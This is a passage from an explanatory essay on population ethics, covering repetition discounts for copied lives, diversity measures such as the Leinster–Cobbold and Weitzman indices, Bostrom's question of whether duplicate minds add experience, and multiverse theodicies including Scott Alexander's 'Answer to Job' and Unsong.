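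Kent also considers whether different lives could run out. If the space of possible lives is compact, roughly meaning that finitely many regions can cover it however small they are, then for any chosen distance, a large enough population must include at least two lives closer together than that. Kent does not assume that humanity could reach the required size, which might be far larger than the number of people who could ever live in the part of the universe we can reach.

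Even a very large supply of types might be mostly mediocre. Suppose there is one type at level 10, two at level 9 and so on down to ten at level 1. With a halving discount, the average level tends to 4. If there are instead ten types at level 10, nine at level 9 and so on down to one at level 1, it tends to 7.

It isn't obvious which pattern is more realistic. MacAskill argues that creative insight or appreciation of the sublime can't be barely good, whereas riding a bicycle can, and he sees no reason to think that many experiences can only be barely good. A commenter on Forethought's summary found it equally plausible that barely good lives come in more varieties than excellent ones. Parfit's roller-coaster lives could also come in many varieties.

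If there are enough different types of life at low welfare, valuing variety can bring back a form of the Repugnant Conclusion. In the halving model, no number of copies of a life at level 10 can score more than 20, but twenty-one different lives at level 1 score 21. Livermore describes a similar choice between Small World, where a hundred thousand people have varied and extremely fulfilling lives, and Small Wild World, where the same number have extraordinarily varied lives that are barely worth living. A theory that values diversity might rank Small Wild World higher, although Livermore suspects that a population that small could not be diverse enough to make up for the lost welfare. A much bigger population, Larger Wild World, might be diverse enough.

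Livermore also considers declining returns to population and a minimum level of diversity that no increase in population could outweigh. Both would limit how much variety a planner could give up for a larger population, but the planner could still accept worse lives in exchange for more variety.

### Costs and competing uses of resources

Some lives may take more resources than others, so the optimizer has to compare the value each option adds per unit of resources. Kent expects scanning a person's brain to take far more resources than copying the resulting software. Any work to make an emulation run more efficiently would also be needed only once per person. Suppose a scan takes four units and running a life takes one. The first life at level 9 adds 9 points for five units, or 1.8 points per unit. A second life at level 10 adds 5 points for one unit, and a third adds 2.5. The optimizer makes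 three lives at level 10 before scanning anybody else, whereas it would have moved on after one if every life took the same resources.

Differences in the resources that lives require can also lower quality, even without a diversity term. If a life at level 5 takes a quarter of the resources of a life at level 10, the total view ranks four lives at level 5, with a total of 20, above one life at level 10. A repetition discount could reverse this ranking if the four lives were copies of one another. If each copy counted half as much as the one before, their total would be only 9.375.

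Choosing variety may also mean fewer lives rather than worse ones. In Livermore's Copied Colonies scenario, a society sends frozen embryos to other solar systems in vessels that will each support about a million people. Using genetically identical embryos in every vessel would let it build more colonies, but their inhabitants would live very similar lives. Suppose the society could build twelve identical colonies or ten different ones, each worth 1 point before any discount. If each copy counts 3% less than the one before, the identical colonies score about 10.2 in total, compared with 10 for the different ones. At 5%, the identical colonies score only about 9.2, so the ten different colonies are better.

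The opportunity cost of a life is the value of the best alternative use of its resources. In the original model, an optimizer with resources for five lives creates none below level 6. With resources for twenty lives, it goes down to level 2, and with resources for twenty-nine, it goes down to level 1. An optimizer with unlimited resources gives up nothing by creating a life at level 1, so any life that raises the score is worth adding.

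Forethought contrasts God with future human beings. A God with unlimited resources chooses between a life that is good on balance and nothing at all, so a new life only has to add some value. People with limited resources choose between a new kind of good life and an even better life of a familiar kind, so the new life has to add more value than the familiar one. This is a much higher standard unless the repetition discount is steep.

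An optimizer could also spend resources on improving existing lives. Suppose the resources needed to create one life could instead raise the score by 2 points through better care for existing people. An optimizer that chose this care whenever the options tied would stop creating people after the sixteenth life. The average would be 7.25, and the types at levels 2 and 1 would never enter. Growing wealth could restart the descent if the optimizer used up the better options and still had resources left.

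### Welfare floors and critical levels

The most direct way to stop the descent is a welfare floor, which forbids the optimizer from making lives below a chosen level. With a floor of 6 in the ten-type model, the optimizer makes equal numbers of lives at levels 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6, and the average tends to 8.

A critical level α can also stop the descent, but the result depends on whether the objective subtracts α before or after applying the discount. Suppose α is 4. If the objective subtracts it before the discount, the first life at level 10 adds 6 points and the second adds 3. If it subtracts α afterwards, they add 6 and 1. The table gives the results for an optimizer with resources for twenty lives.

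| Rule | Lives made | Types used | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving discount only | 20 | 9 | 137 | 6.85 |
| Discount with a floor of 6 | 20 | 5 | 160 | 8 |
| α = 4, subtracted before the discount | 20 | 6 | 157 | 7.85 |
| α = 4, subtracted after the discount | 8 | 6 | 64 | 8 |

The floor reduces variety but increases total welfare, because resources go to better lives instead of lives below 6. The discounted score falls from 87 to 75. The loss is more troubling when resources are unlimited, because the floor then excludes good lives without making room for better ones. The cutoff is also abrupt, since a new type at level 6 may earn 6 points of credit while one at 5.99 isn't allowed. A floor at zero would allow every life worth living and prevent the optimizer from creating lives with negative welfare for a novelty bonus, but average welfare could fall almost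 to zero if most of the available lives were barely good.

Subtracting α before applying the discount also excludes types at or below level 4, and the average tends to 7.5. But it leads to the Sadistic Conclusion described earlier, because one new life at level −1 contributes −5, while three new lives at levels 3, 2 and 1 contribute −6 in total.

Subtracting α after the discount has this problem too, and it also makes excellent lives count as losses once they have been repeated. A third life at level 10, the best in the model, would receive only 2.5 points of discounted credit, so subtracting 4 gives −1.5. The optimizer therefore stops after eight lives, even if more resources are available.

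### Falling averages and harm to existing people

The first twenty-nine choices in the ten-type model harm no one. Every new life is worth living and leaves everyone else's welfare unchanged, and total welfare rises from 10 with one life to 185 with twenty-nine. The average falls only because most of the new people are less well off than those already there. On the average view that fall is itself a loss, but on the total view the loss is that the same resources could have made better lives. If different people would have lived those better lives, nobody in the model can complain that they were made worse off.

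An optimizer that can change existing lives is more dangerous than one that makes only harmless additions, because it can raise its score by harming someone. Suppose two people live identical lives at level 10. If the discount halves the value of the second life, their combined score is 15. Changing one of them into a new type at level 6 raises the score to 16, although that person loses 4 points of welfare. Restricting the optimizer to creating new people would prevent this, but a welfare floor of 6 would not.

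Livermore uses two cases to separate the treatment of existing people from decisions about who will exist. In one, a medicine can save either a few members of a small group with a rare culture or an equal number from a large, homogeneous group. In the other, a scarce fertility treatment can go to either group. Diversity favours the small group in both cases. Livermore suggests that equal respect may be important enough to settle who gets the medicine, but that diversity might reasonably influence the fertility decision, which affects existing people less and has a large effect on who will exist.

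A discount can also direct benefits away from people who need them more. Forethought responds to a reader who imagined a billion people living similar, equally good lives and asked whether extra resources should go to creating a single wealthy tycoon, since nobody yet lives that way, rather than to improving everyone's life a little. MacAskill agrees that creating the tycoon can be better under his theory, but only if the tycoon's life becomes different in kind. If variety stays the same, the less equal distribution of a given total is never better under his theory.

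He sees a similar problem with discounting whole lives. Such a rule would favour helping existing people with very unusual lives over people with ordinary ones, even if the ordinary people were worse off and would benefit more. This is a major reason Forethought leans towards applying the discount to experiences instead. An unusual person's relief from a common illness would then count as a common benefit. However, people with rare experiences would still have an advantage, and an ordinary person's happiness would still count for less because it resembled someone else's.

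## When two lives count as the same

A repetition discount needs a rule for what counts as a repeat, and this rule affects an optimizer's choices as much as the steepness of the discount does. Even for exact copies, which seem like the easy case, philosophers disagree about whether a second copy of a conscious mind adds a second experience.

### One experience or two

In *Quantity of experience*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2006) imagines two brains in the same conscious state, identical down to the last atom. One view, which he calls Duplication, is that the brains have two separate but indistinguishable experiences. The opposite view, Unification, is that there is only one experience and both brains underlie it. This question is separate from personal identity, since one person could in principle have both experiences.

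Unification, the view that identical lives contain only one set of experiences between them, would change the planner's original choice without any diversity term. On this view, a million copies of a life at level 100 have a total welfare of 100, while a million different lives at an average of 97 have a total of 97 million. MacAskill finds Unification combined with something like the total view in the story "Answer to Job".

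Bostrom defends Duplication by arguing that Unification has far-fetched consequences. If somebody were about to copy a brain in severe pain, Unification implies that the copy would add no pain, so anyone who cares only about experiences would have no reason to object. Torturing a person would be equally harmless if an exact copy of the resulting brain state existed elsewhere.

The problem gets worse if the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thinks the cosmological evidence suggests. Random processes would then almost certainly produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever anyone did. Under Unification, every possible experience would already exist, so nobody could cause a pain or a pleasure.

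Ordinary observations would also stop being good evidence in such a universe. Suppose the cosmic background radiation has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin. Nearly everyone who measures it will see 2.7, and a few who are deceived will see 3.1, which is why seeing 2.7 is good evidence for 2.7. But if identical experiences count as one, each possible experience of seeing 2.7 or 3.1 exists exactly once, so neither reading is more common than the other.

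Bostrom adds that Unification is odd. If it were true, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state no other brain has ever been in, and stop at 10:34, when it enters one that already exists in a distant galaxy.

Bostrom found only one explicit defender of Unification, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. In *One Self*, Zuboff (1990) imagines you and a duplicate lying unconscious side by side while your bodies exchange parts, bit by bit, until they have swapped every part. No single exchange seems to move you to the other side, yet by the end you seem to have switched places. Zuboff concludes that one person was in both places all along. Bostrom replies that two streams of experience can exist throughout, one for each lump of brain matter, however we describe who ended up where.

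Duplication is a claim about how many experiences there are, not how much each is worth. One participant in the discussion of *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* asks whether people who care less about extra copies believe in Unification, or hold the ethical view that two identical streams are not twice as valuable as one. Kent's replication futility is an ethical view, although it leads to the same value for a set of happy copies as Unification does. The difference matters for pain because a planner can limit an ethical discount to good experiences, whereas Unification, as a claim about which experiences exist, must apply to pleasure and pain alike.

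An ethical discount still has trouble with an infinite universe. A commenter on MacAskill's replies to his critics argued that if every type of experience already exists infinitely many times, every type has reached its maximum value under MacAskill's theory, and no local action can add more.

### Slicing a computer in two

If copying a mind adds an experience, the new experience should appear at some point. Bostrom looks for that point in a computer made of copper wires. He assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and that this one runs a simulated mind in a simulated world.

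1. Current flows along each wire as the program runs.
2. Someone imagines a plane running lengthwise through each wire and dividing it into two halves. No current crosses the plane.
3. Someone inserts a thin sheet of insulation along the plane.
4. Someone cuts through the insulation and moves the halves far apart, adjusting the power supply so that each has the current and voltage of the original.

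The same procedure splits the memory and the logic gates, producing two computers that run the same program. If Duplication is true, the procedure starts with one stream of experience and ends with two.

Bostrom concludes that the second stream appears when the insulation goes in, because imagining a plane changes nothing and the last step only separates two halves that already work independently. Before the insulation is added, current would flow around a blockage in the upper half by crossing into the lower half. Afterwards it can't, and each half would respond separately if its inputs changed. The number of minds therefore seems to depend partly on what the components would do in circumstances that never arise.

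This would make copies very easy to make. The insulation changes neither the program nor the path of the current, yet it would double the number of experiences. If the simulated mind has a welfare level of 10, slicing the computer would raise total welfare from 10 to 20, so the total view would favour slicing every such computer. With a halving discount the second stream would add 5, and under Unification it would add nothing. Someone who finds it absurd that insulation could double the happiness in a computer has a reason to doubt Duplication or to give less credit for copies.

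Someone could also add the insulation gradually, one component at a time. The first few changes create no new experience, because a single logic gate is too simple to support one. Once a large enough part of the circuit exists in duplicate for long enough, fragments of a second stream of experience appear. Each fragment is a full copy of part of the original stream.

Alternatively, the insulation might start out too thin to block any current and thicken everywhere at once. Bostrom thinks the quantity of experience could then rise smoothly from one to two. He supports this by imagining a computer whose gates give the right output only 99% of the time, but which happens to complete a run without an error. If the gates became less and less reliable, there would be no plausible error rate at which experience suddenly vanished. He concludes that a system could support, for example, 0.85 of an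 experience. There would be less of the experience in the same sense that one person's pain is less than the same pain in two people, but it would not feel any fainter.

An objective would then have to score fractions of a copy. If each additional copy is worth half as much as the one before, *n* copies of a life at level *v* are worth 2*v*(1 − (1/2)^*n*). Two copies of a life at level 10 are worth 15, and one and a half copies are worth about 12.9.

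### Near copies

A discount that applies only to exact copies is easy to avoid with trivial variations, such as MacAskill's change of shade. Suppose a gardener at level 99 can see twenty objects, and each could be any of ten colours without affecting the gardener's welfare. That allows 10^20 different lives. An optimizer that discounts only exact copies could make all of these gardeners at full credit before it had any reason to make a sailor at level 97. MacAskill spent some time trying to base his theory on Unification, but found that it recommended this kind of near-monoculture, which he had wanted to avoid.

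Sorting lives into broader types, such as gardeners and sailors, still leaves a problem at the boundaries between types. The economists Nehring and Puppe note in *Diversity* that in almost every interesting case, *x* can be similar to *y* and *y* to *z* without *x* being similar to *z*. A long series of lives, each differing from the next by one small habit, could lead from the gardener to the sailor. Wherever the boundary falls, two nearly identical lives will belong to different types, so an optimizer can earn credit for a new type with a tiny change.

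A similarity measure avoids sharp boundaries. It gives every pair of lives a number from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). A discount can then depend on how much a new life resembles all the existing ones. In one simple version, a new life contributes *w* × (1/2)^*s*, where *w* is its welfare level and *s* is the sum of its similarities to existing lives. The table uses invented similarities to show the options for a planner who has already created one gardener.

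| Next life | Welfare | Similarity to the gardener | Credit if only exact copies lose half | Credit with the similarity measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical gardener | 99 | 1 | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Gardener with a different lamp | 99 | 0.999 | 99 | 49.5 |
| Sailor | 97 | 0.07 | 97 | 92.4 |

If only exact copies lose credit, the planner changes the lamp. With the similarity measure, the planner makes the sailor.

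### What a similarity measure assumes

Anyone using a similarity-based diversity measure has to define similarity themselves. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) describes its measures as almost completely neutral about what similarity means. Biologists can use shared genes or shared traits. In *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, Leinster and Meckes (2015) suggest a cruder scale for species, with 0.8 for two in the same genus, 0.5 for two in the same family and 0 otherwise.

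Experiences have no such family tree. Livermore thinks some rough comparisons are uncontroversial: the experiences of two horses are more alike than those of a horse and a cat, which are more alike than those of a horse and an octopus. But a ranking doesn't establish whether the similarity between the horse and the cat is 0.9 or 0.2, which we need to calculate a discount.

The choice of scale can undo the remedy. One formula that Leinster and Meckes discuss converts a distance *d* into a similarity of *e*^−*d*, so a distance of 1 gives a similarity of about 0.37. If the designer makes the unit of distance ten times smaller, the same two lives are 10 apart and their similarity falls to about 0.00005. With a small enough unit, even two gardeners who differ only in their lamps have a similarity near zero, and changing the lamp earns nearly full credit again.

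The designer also has to decide which features matter. A whale is like a rhinoceros because both are mammals, and like a shark because both live in the ocean. Nehring and Puppe propose listing the relevant features, giving each a weight, and counting that weight once however many items have the feature. A new item then adds only the weights of features that no existing item has, so it can never add more to a large collection than to a smaller one contained in it. But someone still has to choose the weights, and with ten items there could be up to 1,023 of them, one for each group of items that might share a feature.

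### Four measures of diversity

A diversity term can also score a whole population. The table compares three populations of a hundred lives on four measures. It uses the similarities from the previous example, and the distance between two lives is one minus their similarity.

| Population | Number of types | Entropy-based effective number | Leinster–Cobbold index | Weitzman diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
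| 50 gardeners and 50 sailors | 2 | 2 | 1.87 | 0.93 |
| 99 gardeners and 1 sailor | 2 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 0.93 |
| 50 gardeners with a red lamp and 50 with a blue lamp | 2 | 2 | 1.0005 | 0.001 |

Counting types rewards having at least one of each. Ninety-nine gardeners score 1, and adding one sailor raises the score to 2, so an optimizer could include one member of each type and use its remaining resources for copies. If a different lamp is enough to make a life a different type, a hundred lives that differ only in lamp colour score 100.

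The entropy-based measure also accounts for how evenly the population is split among types. It equals exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*), where *p* is each type's share of the population. The result is an effective number, because a population split equally among *n* types scores *n*. A token sailor now adds only 0.06 to the score. But the measure still treats all types as equally different, so gardeners split equally among a hundred lamp colours score 100.

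The score also depends only on proportions. Leinster and Meckes point out that if half of a well-mixed forest burns down, its diversity stays the same. An optimizer could even raise the score by getting rid of common lives. Removing 98 of the 99 gardeners would raise it from 1.06 to 2.

Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold introduced an ecological index that takes similarity into account. The version used in the table is 1 divided by the average similarity between two individuals picked at random, where the same individual can be picked twice. If every pair had a similarity of 0.999, the gardeners' score could not rise above about 1.001, however many lamp colours there were.

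This index rewards a balance between groups of similar types, rather than equal numbers of every type. Leinster and Meckes consider a pond with one species of newt and two similar species of frog. With the similarities they chose, the most diverse mix is about 48% newts and 26% of each frog. A parameter *q* controls how much weight rare types receive, and they prove that there is always a mix that is the most diverse at every value of *q*. An optimizer whose only objective was diversity could use that mix and ignore *q*. If its objective also included welfare, the choice of *q* could matter, because *q* affects how much diversity is lost by moving away from that mix.

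The index can also rise when a type disappears. Leinster and Meckes describe a forest with one species of oak and eleven of pine, all equally common, where losing one pine species increases diversity because pines dominate the forest less. They think this is reasonable, and that anyone who values every species can assign lower similarities between them. But lowering the similarities between near copies would again reward changing the lamp.

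*Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) gives a case that is harder to defend, using three points on a circle. The points can stand for a sailor, a gardener, and a gardener who sometimes sails. The occasional sailor has a similarity of 0.92 to the gardener and 0.45 to the sailor, while the gardener and the sailor have a similarity of 0.07 to each other. Replacing the occasional sailor with an exact copy of the gardener raises the Leinster–Cobbold index from 1.53 to 1.70, even though the population now has two kinds of life instead of three. The index rises because the occasional sailor resembled both of the others, while the copy resembles only one.

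The economist Martin Weitzman (1992) builds the diversity of a set from the distances between its members. Dowden (2011), in *An axiomatic approach to diversity*, gives the general rule:

V(S) = max over *i* of [V(S without *i*) + distance from *i* to its nearest neighbour in the rest of S]

Applying it means removing one member, calculating the diversity of the rest, and adding the distance from the removed member to its nearest neighbour. This is repeated for each member, and the highest total is the score. In one of Dowden's examples, A is 13 from D, D is 8 from F, and A is 21 from F. Removing D leaves A and F, which are 21 apart, and adding D's distance of 8 from F gives 29. This is the score, because removing A or F gives only 21. Replacing D with an item that is 2 from F and 21 from A lowers the score to 23.

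Weitzman's measure scores a population by the distances between lives, so exact copies add nothing. Ninety-nine identical gardeners and one sailor score the same as fifty identical gardeners and fifty identical sailors. Near copies each add a small distance, and the total has no limit. If 1,001 gardeners each had a different lamp colour, and this put each life 0.001 away from every other, they would score 1, more than any mixture of identical gardeners and identical sailors.

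Another odd result, which Nehring and Puppe note, is that an item can add more to a larger set than to a smaller one. In Dowden's example, A adds 13 to a set containing only D, but 21 to one containing D and F. With a repetition discount, an item can instead add less to the larger set.

Small changes to the calculation matter too. Livermore describes a version that starts with any member and repeatedly adds the nearest one left. This gives 21 for A, D and F, the same as for A and F alone, so D adds nothing. Replacing D with a near copy of F raises the score to 23, which reverses Weitzman's ranking.

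Many machine-learning researchers use a simpler measure, the average distance between pairs, which has a more serious flaw. Mironov and Prokhorenkova show that for sixteen points in a square, this average is highest when each corner holds four identical points. The average distance is 0.91 in that arrangement, compared with 0.71 for points spread over the whole square. An optimizer that maximized this measure over lives would make copies of a few extreme types and nothing in between.

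Mironov and Prokhorenkova propose three requirements for a measure of diversity among a fixed number of items. Increasing the distance between any two items should raise the score, as should replacing a duplicate with something new, and a tiny change in the distances should never make the score jump. None of the fourteen existing measures they examined, including the Vendi Score used in machine learning, meets all three. They constructed two that do, but both are too slow to compute for large collections. The requirements are hard to meet together because even the smallest change to a duplicate turns it into something new.

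### Lives or experiences

Whether a world is repetitive also depends on what the objective compares. Livermore illustrates this with two worlds in which Abe, Betty and Caleb each have three experiences, drawn from the types X, Y and Z.

| Person | Left World | Right World |
|---|---|---|
| Abe | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Z |
| Betty | X, Y, Y | X, Y, Z |
| Caleb | X, Z, Z | X, Y, Z |

Every type of experience occurs three times in each world, so the worlds are equally diverse if we compare experiences. If we compare lives, Left World has three different lives, while Right World has one life lived three times.

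Suppose each experience is worth 1 point and each further copy counts for half as much as the one before. When the discount applies to experiences, each type contributes 1 + 0.5 + 0.25, and both worlds score 5.25. When it applies to lives, Right World still scores 5.25, because its three identical lives contribute 3, 1.5 and 0.75. Left World scores 9, because none of its lives is a repeat.

Right World looks better from each person's point of view if people benefit from variety in their own lives. Livermore sets this aside by assuming that total welfare is the same in both worlds, so that Caleb's second Z is as good as the first.

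He prefers to compare lives because a life has a clear boundary, whereas it is hard to say where one experience ends and the next begins. A person's experiences also depend so much on one another that it may be impossible to consider them separately. This argument is more practical than moral, and it is in tension with MacAskill's reason for preferring experiences, which was to avoid neglecting people whose lives are ordinary. The same question arises for larger units. If Abe, Betty and Caleb were towns, Right World would consist of three identical towns.

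Exact repetition is easier to avoid when the unit of comparison is larger. Two people whose lives differ only on the last day have different lives. Three types of experience in three time slots allow twenty-seven sequences, so an optimizer that compared whole lives and discounted only exact copies could make twenty-seven "different" people without creating any new type of experience.

Comparing lives by how much they overlap would reduce this incentive. In Left World, two thirds of Abe's experiences match Betty's and two thirds match Caleb's, while Betty and Caleb share one third. With these fractions as similarities, the Leinster–Cobbold index gives Left World an effective number of about 1.4 lives instead of 3.

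Livermore suggests a more sophisticated method: treat each life as a distribution over experiences and measure the distance between lives with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing probability distributions. In this example the distance between Abe and Betty would be infinite, because Abe has experience Z and Betty never does, so the formula would need adjusting before an optimizer could use it. A simple distribution also ignores order, so someone who failed for years and then succeeded could count as living the same life as someone who succeeded first and then failed.

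## Theodicies in which a good creator makes worse worlds

Long before anyone thought of copying minds, theologians used ideas much like a repetition discount to explain why a perfect creator would make imperfect things.

The problem of evil is that an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God could apparently prevent undeserved suffering and would want to, so the suffering we see is evidence that no such God exists. A theodicy tries to explain why God would allow this suffering. The problem of no best world is that any world would be better if it contained more good, so whatever God makes, God could have made something better. This seems to conflict with perfect goodness.

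### The principle of plenitude

One old answer is that a complete creation includes lesser things as well as greater ones. Plotinus, a third-century philosopher, held that the highest good overflows and produces every level of being, down to the lowest. He compared people who complain about the lower levels to theatregoers who object that some characters in a play aren't heroes. The historian Arthur Lovejoy traced this idea from Plato onwards in *The Great Chain of Being* (1936) and named it the principle of plenitude.

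Augustine had a simpler reason for accepting lesser things, which was that God had made the better things too. *The Skeptical Challenge of the Theistic Multiverse* (Pittard, 2022) quotes his reply to people who wished that God had made a better world, without sinners, instead of ours. Augustine called the wish that nothing lower existed "not right reason, but grudging weakness", and compared it to looking at the heavens and wishing that there were no earth.

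Aquinas held that a world with one angel and one stone is better than a world with two angels. In a passage that Pittard takes from Lovejoy, Aquinas explains that a universe becomes perfect "in proportion to the diversity of natures in it", not by having more individuals of the same nature. Suppose an angel is worth 100 and a stone 1. If we simply add these values, the two angels are worth 200 and the angel and stone 101, so Aquinas's ranking requires the second angel to add less than 1. Augustine's argument doesn't require this, because it gives God a reason to make the stone in addition to the angels but not in place of one.

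Leibniz thought God created a single universe, the best possible one. According to a Church Times article, he believed that the best world would contain the greatest variety of things produced in the simplest ways, along with as much happiness as possible. The article compares this to building a library, which nobody would fill with copies of the best book ever written. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a second copy gives a reader nothing new, whereas a second happy life is good for the person who lives it.

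In his replies for Forethought, MacAskill names Plato, Plotinus, Aquinas, Leibniz and Lovejoy as thinkers who discussed the value of variety before him.

### The multiverse theodicy

Several modern philosophers have developed Augustine's argument into a theory about many universes. In their terms, a universe is a connected region of space and time, and the world is everything that exists, which may include many universes with no connection between them. John McHarry, Peter Forrest and Donald Turner proposed versions of the theory. Kraay (2010), in *Theism, Possible Worlds, and the Multiverse*, argues that God would create all and only the universes worth creating, and that the result is the one best possible world. The argument runs roughly as follows:

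1. A universe is worth creating if it would be better than nothing at all.
2. Adding a universe worth creating to any world makes that world better.
3. God can create any number of universes, and creating one never prevents God from creating another.
4. A perfectly good God would therefore create every universe worth creating, and no others.
5. Our universe contains terrible evils but more good than evil, so it is worth creating.
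6. God would therefore create our universe, and its evils are not strong evidence against God's existence.

*In Defense of No Best World* restates Kraay's reason for thinking that no world could be better than this multiverse. Any other world would leave out a universe worth creating or include one that isn't, and either change seems to make the world worse.

In *The Multiverse Theodicy Meets Population Ethics*, Li and Saad (2023) point out that the argument could explain much more than evil. If God created every universe worth creating, we should expect some to be mostly empty, some to give their inhabitants little evidence of God, and some to be worse than others. They think this makes the theodicy more attractive than a separate explanation for each puzzle, but they go on to reject the theodicy.

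Multiverse theodicies differ on which universes God would create, and *Against Multiverse Theodicies* (Monton, 2010) compares them. McHarry's God creates every universe that is better than nothing, and Turner's creates every universe with more good than evil. Kraay says there is an objective threshold but does not say where it lies. Forrest adds the condition that no two universes are very similar. Timothy O'Connor requires every significant kind of goodness to exist somewhere, but does not require every good universe to exist.

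A universe can pass a threshold for total value even if some people in it have bad lives. Suppose sixty people in a universe have lives at level 10 and forty have lives at level −10. Its total welfare is 200, so it would pass Turner's test if good and evil were measured by welfare. The philosopher Paul Draper objects that a good God would care about the value of each creature's life, not mainly about the value of the universe. Monton sets this objection aside because the theodicy is meant to allow bad lives in a good universe. He adds that an afterlife might make every life good overall.

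Another objection is that a God who must create the best world has no choice about what to create. As Uckelman notes in *Against the Theistic Multiverse*, Kraay thinks his multiverse is the only possible world. Michael Almeida argued that free will and moral responsibility would then disappear. Monton suggests several replies, including Turner's view that God creates out of love rather than necessity.

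### Monton's duplicates

If a good universe adds value, a second copy of the best universe should add more than a mediocre new one, so these theodicies must explain why God doesn't simply make more copies. According to the discussion under a 2008 blog post by the philosopher Alexander Pruss, Turner assumes the identity of indiscernibles, the principle that things with all the same properties are the same thing. God therefore can't make a second copy of the best universe, because it would be the same universe. McHarry makes this assumption explicitly, and allows the difference between two universes to be trivial.

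Monton argues that the principle is false. Defenders of the theodicy agree that God could make two universes that differ only in the distance between two particles. It would be strange if God could make both when the distances differed slightly, but not when they were equal. Monton also cites Steven French and Michael Redhead, who argued that two quantum particles can share all their properties and still be two.

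Even if the principle is true, Monton thinks God could get around it. God could create a perfect universe named "Universe #1" and another that differs only in being named "Universe #2". Since there would always be another name to use, God could always have created more, so there would still be no best world.

Monton then uses duplicate universes to argue against the answer to the problem of evil. Suppose a universe, U, contains more good than evil, but one of its creatures suffers for no purpose. Nice-U is the same except that this creature is unconscious whenever it would have suffered. Monton argues that God has no reason to create U, because creating another copy of Nice-U would add more good.

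Pittard replies that the objection is wrong to say "instead". It would be odd to criticize a man for smiling at a toddler in a shop on the grounds that he could have given money to an orphanage, since he can do both. God can likewise decide in a single act how many universes of every kind to create, so a copy of Nice-U never takes U's place.

If Pittard is right, the theodicy can explain why God makes imperfect universes even if copies have value. A God with no limits has a reason to make U because U adds some good, whether a second Nice-U adds nothing, a little or its full value. The ban on copies matters for the separate problem that there is no best world, because without the ban God can never finish adding good universes. Pittard is inclined to agree with Monton that the multiverse does not solve that problem.

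God might be unable to create every good universe, even without making copies. Pittard describes an argument about bosons, particles that can share the same location. Suppose that for every number, including every infinite one, there is a possible good universe with that many bosons. If God created all these universes, the bosons in them would form a set of some size N. But one of the universes would have to contain 2^N bosons, which is more than N. Pittard advises theists to be wary of this argument, because similar reasoning challenges the idea that God knows everything.

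### Does another copy add anything?

Defenders of the theodicy can accept that copies are possible but deny that they add value. O'Connor asks why a master artisan would pursue "mere duplication". On this view, goodness depends on which types exist, not on how many instances each has.

Monton responds by imagining a philosopher who tells a community that nobody else needs a happy marriage because John and Jane already have one. Sam and Sarah would still have good reason to want one, even if theirs would be happy in exactly the same way. Monton also imagines discovering that he has duplicates in other universes, and thinks his life would seem no less valuable to him. These examples count strongly against giving copies no value, but less strongly against a partial discount, under which Sam and Sarah's marriage still makes the world better.

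Another reply is that a varied set of universes is better as a whole. Parfit observed that the Louvre would be a worse collection if its less good paintings became copies of the *Mona Lisa*. Similarly, improving our universe might make it a copy of another and leave "one good niche" unfilled. Monton answers that U differs from Nice-U only in containing a creature's pointless suffering, and that a good God would see no value in adding it. Even if the suffering had some aesthetic value, avoiding it would matter far more.

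Pittard thinks our universe could add more variety than this. If pointless evils are as common here as critics say, removing them all would produce a very different universe, with different relationships, communities and virtues. A God who could make only two universes, and only from these two designs, might prefer one of each to two copies of the perfect one.

But the theodicy allows God more than two designs. The full multiverse also contains a universe just like ours except that one fawn does not suffer as it dies in a forest fire. Our universe adds almost no variety to that one. Valuing variety might therefore justify creating some universes with suffering, but it is much harder to justify a particular instance of suffering this way if God could have left it out and still created the same kind of universe.

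### "Answer to Job" and Unsong

In the Bible, Job is a good man who loses his wealth, his children and his health, and asks God why. In Scott Alexander's short story "Answer to Job" (2015; collected in Slate Star Codex Abridged's *Powers, complete mental revision, ultraintelligence, posthumanity…*), God answers him with a version of the multiverse theodicy.

God tells Job that he has already created a perfectly happy and just universe. Job asks why God didn't make this one the same. God answers that two people whose experience is pure bliss are one person, so making this universe identical would have added nobody. Job suggests a tiny difference, such as a cubic sun. God says he has made that universe too, along with every other variation of the perfect universe, about 10^(10^(10^(10^(10^984)))) in all. When he ran out of variations, he made universes with small amounts of evil, and then universes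 with immense amounts. His aim is to create every possible being whose lifetime happiness exceeds its lifetime suffering.

Job asks about people who would have preferred never to be born. God says that his universe is still a net asset as long as such people are a minority. This is a lower standard than the one God has just stated, since it allows lives that contain more suffering than happiness. A universe can also meet this standard and still be bad overall. If ninety people have lives at level 1 and ten have lives at level −100, the total is −910. Job then points out that he would now rather not have been born. God hesitates, disappears, and gives Job twice what he had before.

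Alexander later added a note that, according to commenters, a Christian philosopher had published the idea five years earlier. Alexander used the idea again in *Unsong*, his novel about a world that runs on Jewish mysticism. In Chapter 71, Ana Thurmond asks God why evil exists. God replies that after creating the best world, one should create the second best, because it still contains some beauty and happiness, and continue down the list until wickedness and suffering outweigh the good.

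Ana then sees a vision in which Job asks why God didn't make many perfect universes. God says that he is beyond space, so two perfect universes would be one universe unless their underlying structures differed. The worlds near the centre of God's garden include two of pure bliss, one with a giant Hebrew letter aleph in the middle and the other with a giant bet. After a million million such worlds, God needs stranger additions to tell them apart, and these make evil more likely. Job's world is at the far edge, where almost any other world would have been an abomination.

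In this story, the search for differences itself makes the worlds worse. Few good worlds in *Unsong* are barely worth creating, but a theodicy of this kind could also imply that most are. The proportion depends on how many possible universes there are at each level of goodness, just as the effect of a repetition discount depends on the supply of good types of life.

Ana rejects the answer. She thinks God should have offered people the choice, and that a world with an eternal Hell can't be good on balance, whatever wonders it contains. God agrees that such a world can't be good, and concludes that Hell must not be eternal. He judged the seed from which the world would grow rather than the state it has reached.

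### What the stories assume

The full title of Qualia Computing's *What If God Was a Closed Individualist Presentist Hedonistic Utilitarian* (2018), a blog post that quotes *Unsong* and refers readers to "Answer to Job", adds "with an information theoretic identity of indiscernibles ontology". As the title suggests, the theodicy relies on substantial philosophical assumptions. Three of them determine which universes God creates:

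- **Copies:** Identical experiences count as one, the view that Bostrom calls Unification. A trivial variation counts in full.
- **Total value:** God wants the greatest sum of happiness, so enough happiness can make up for the suffering of others.
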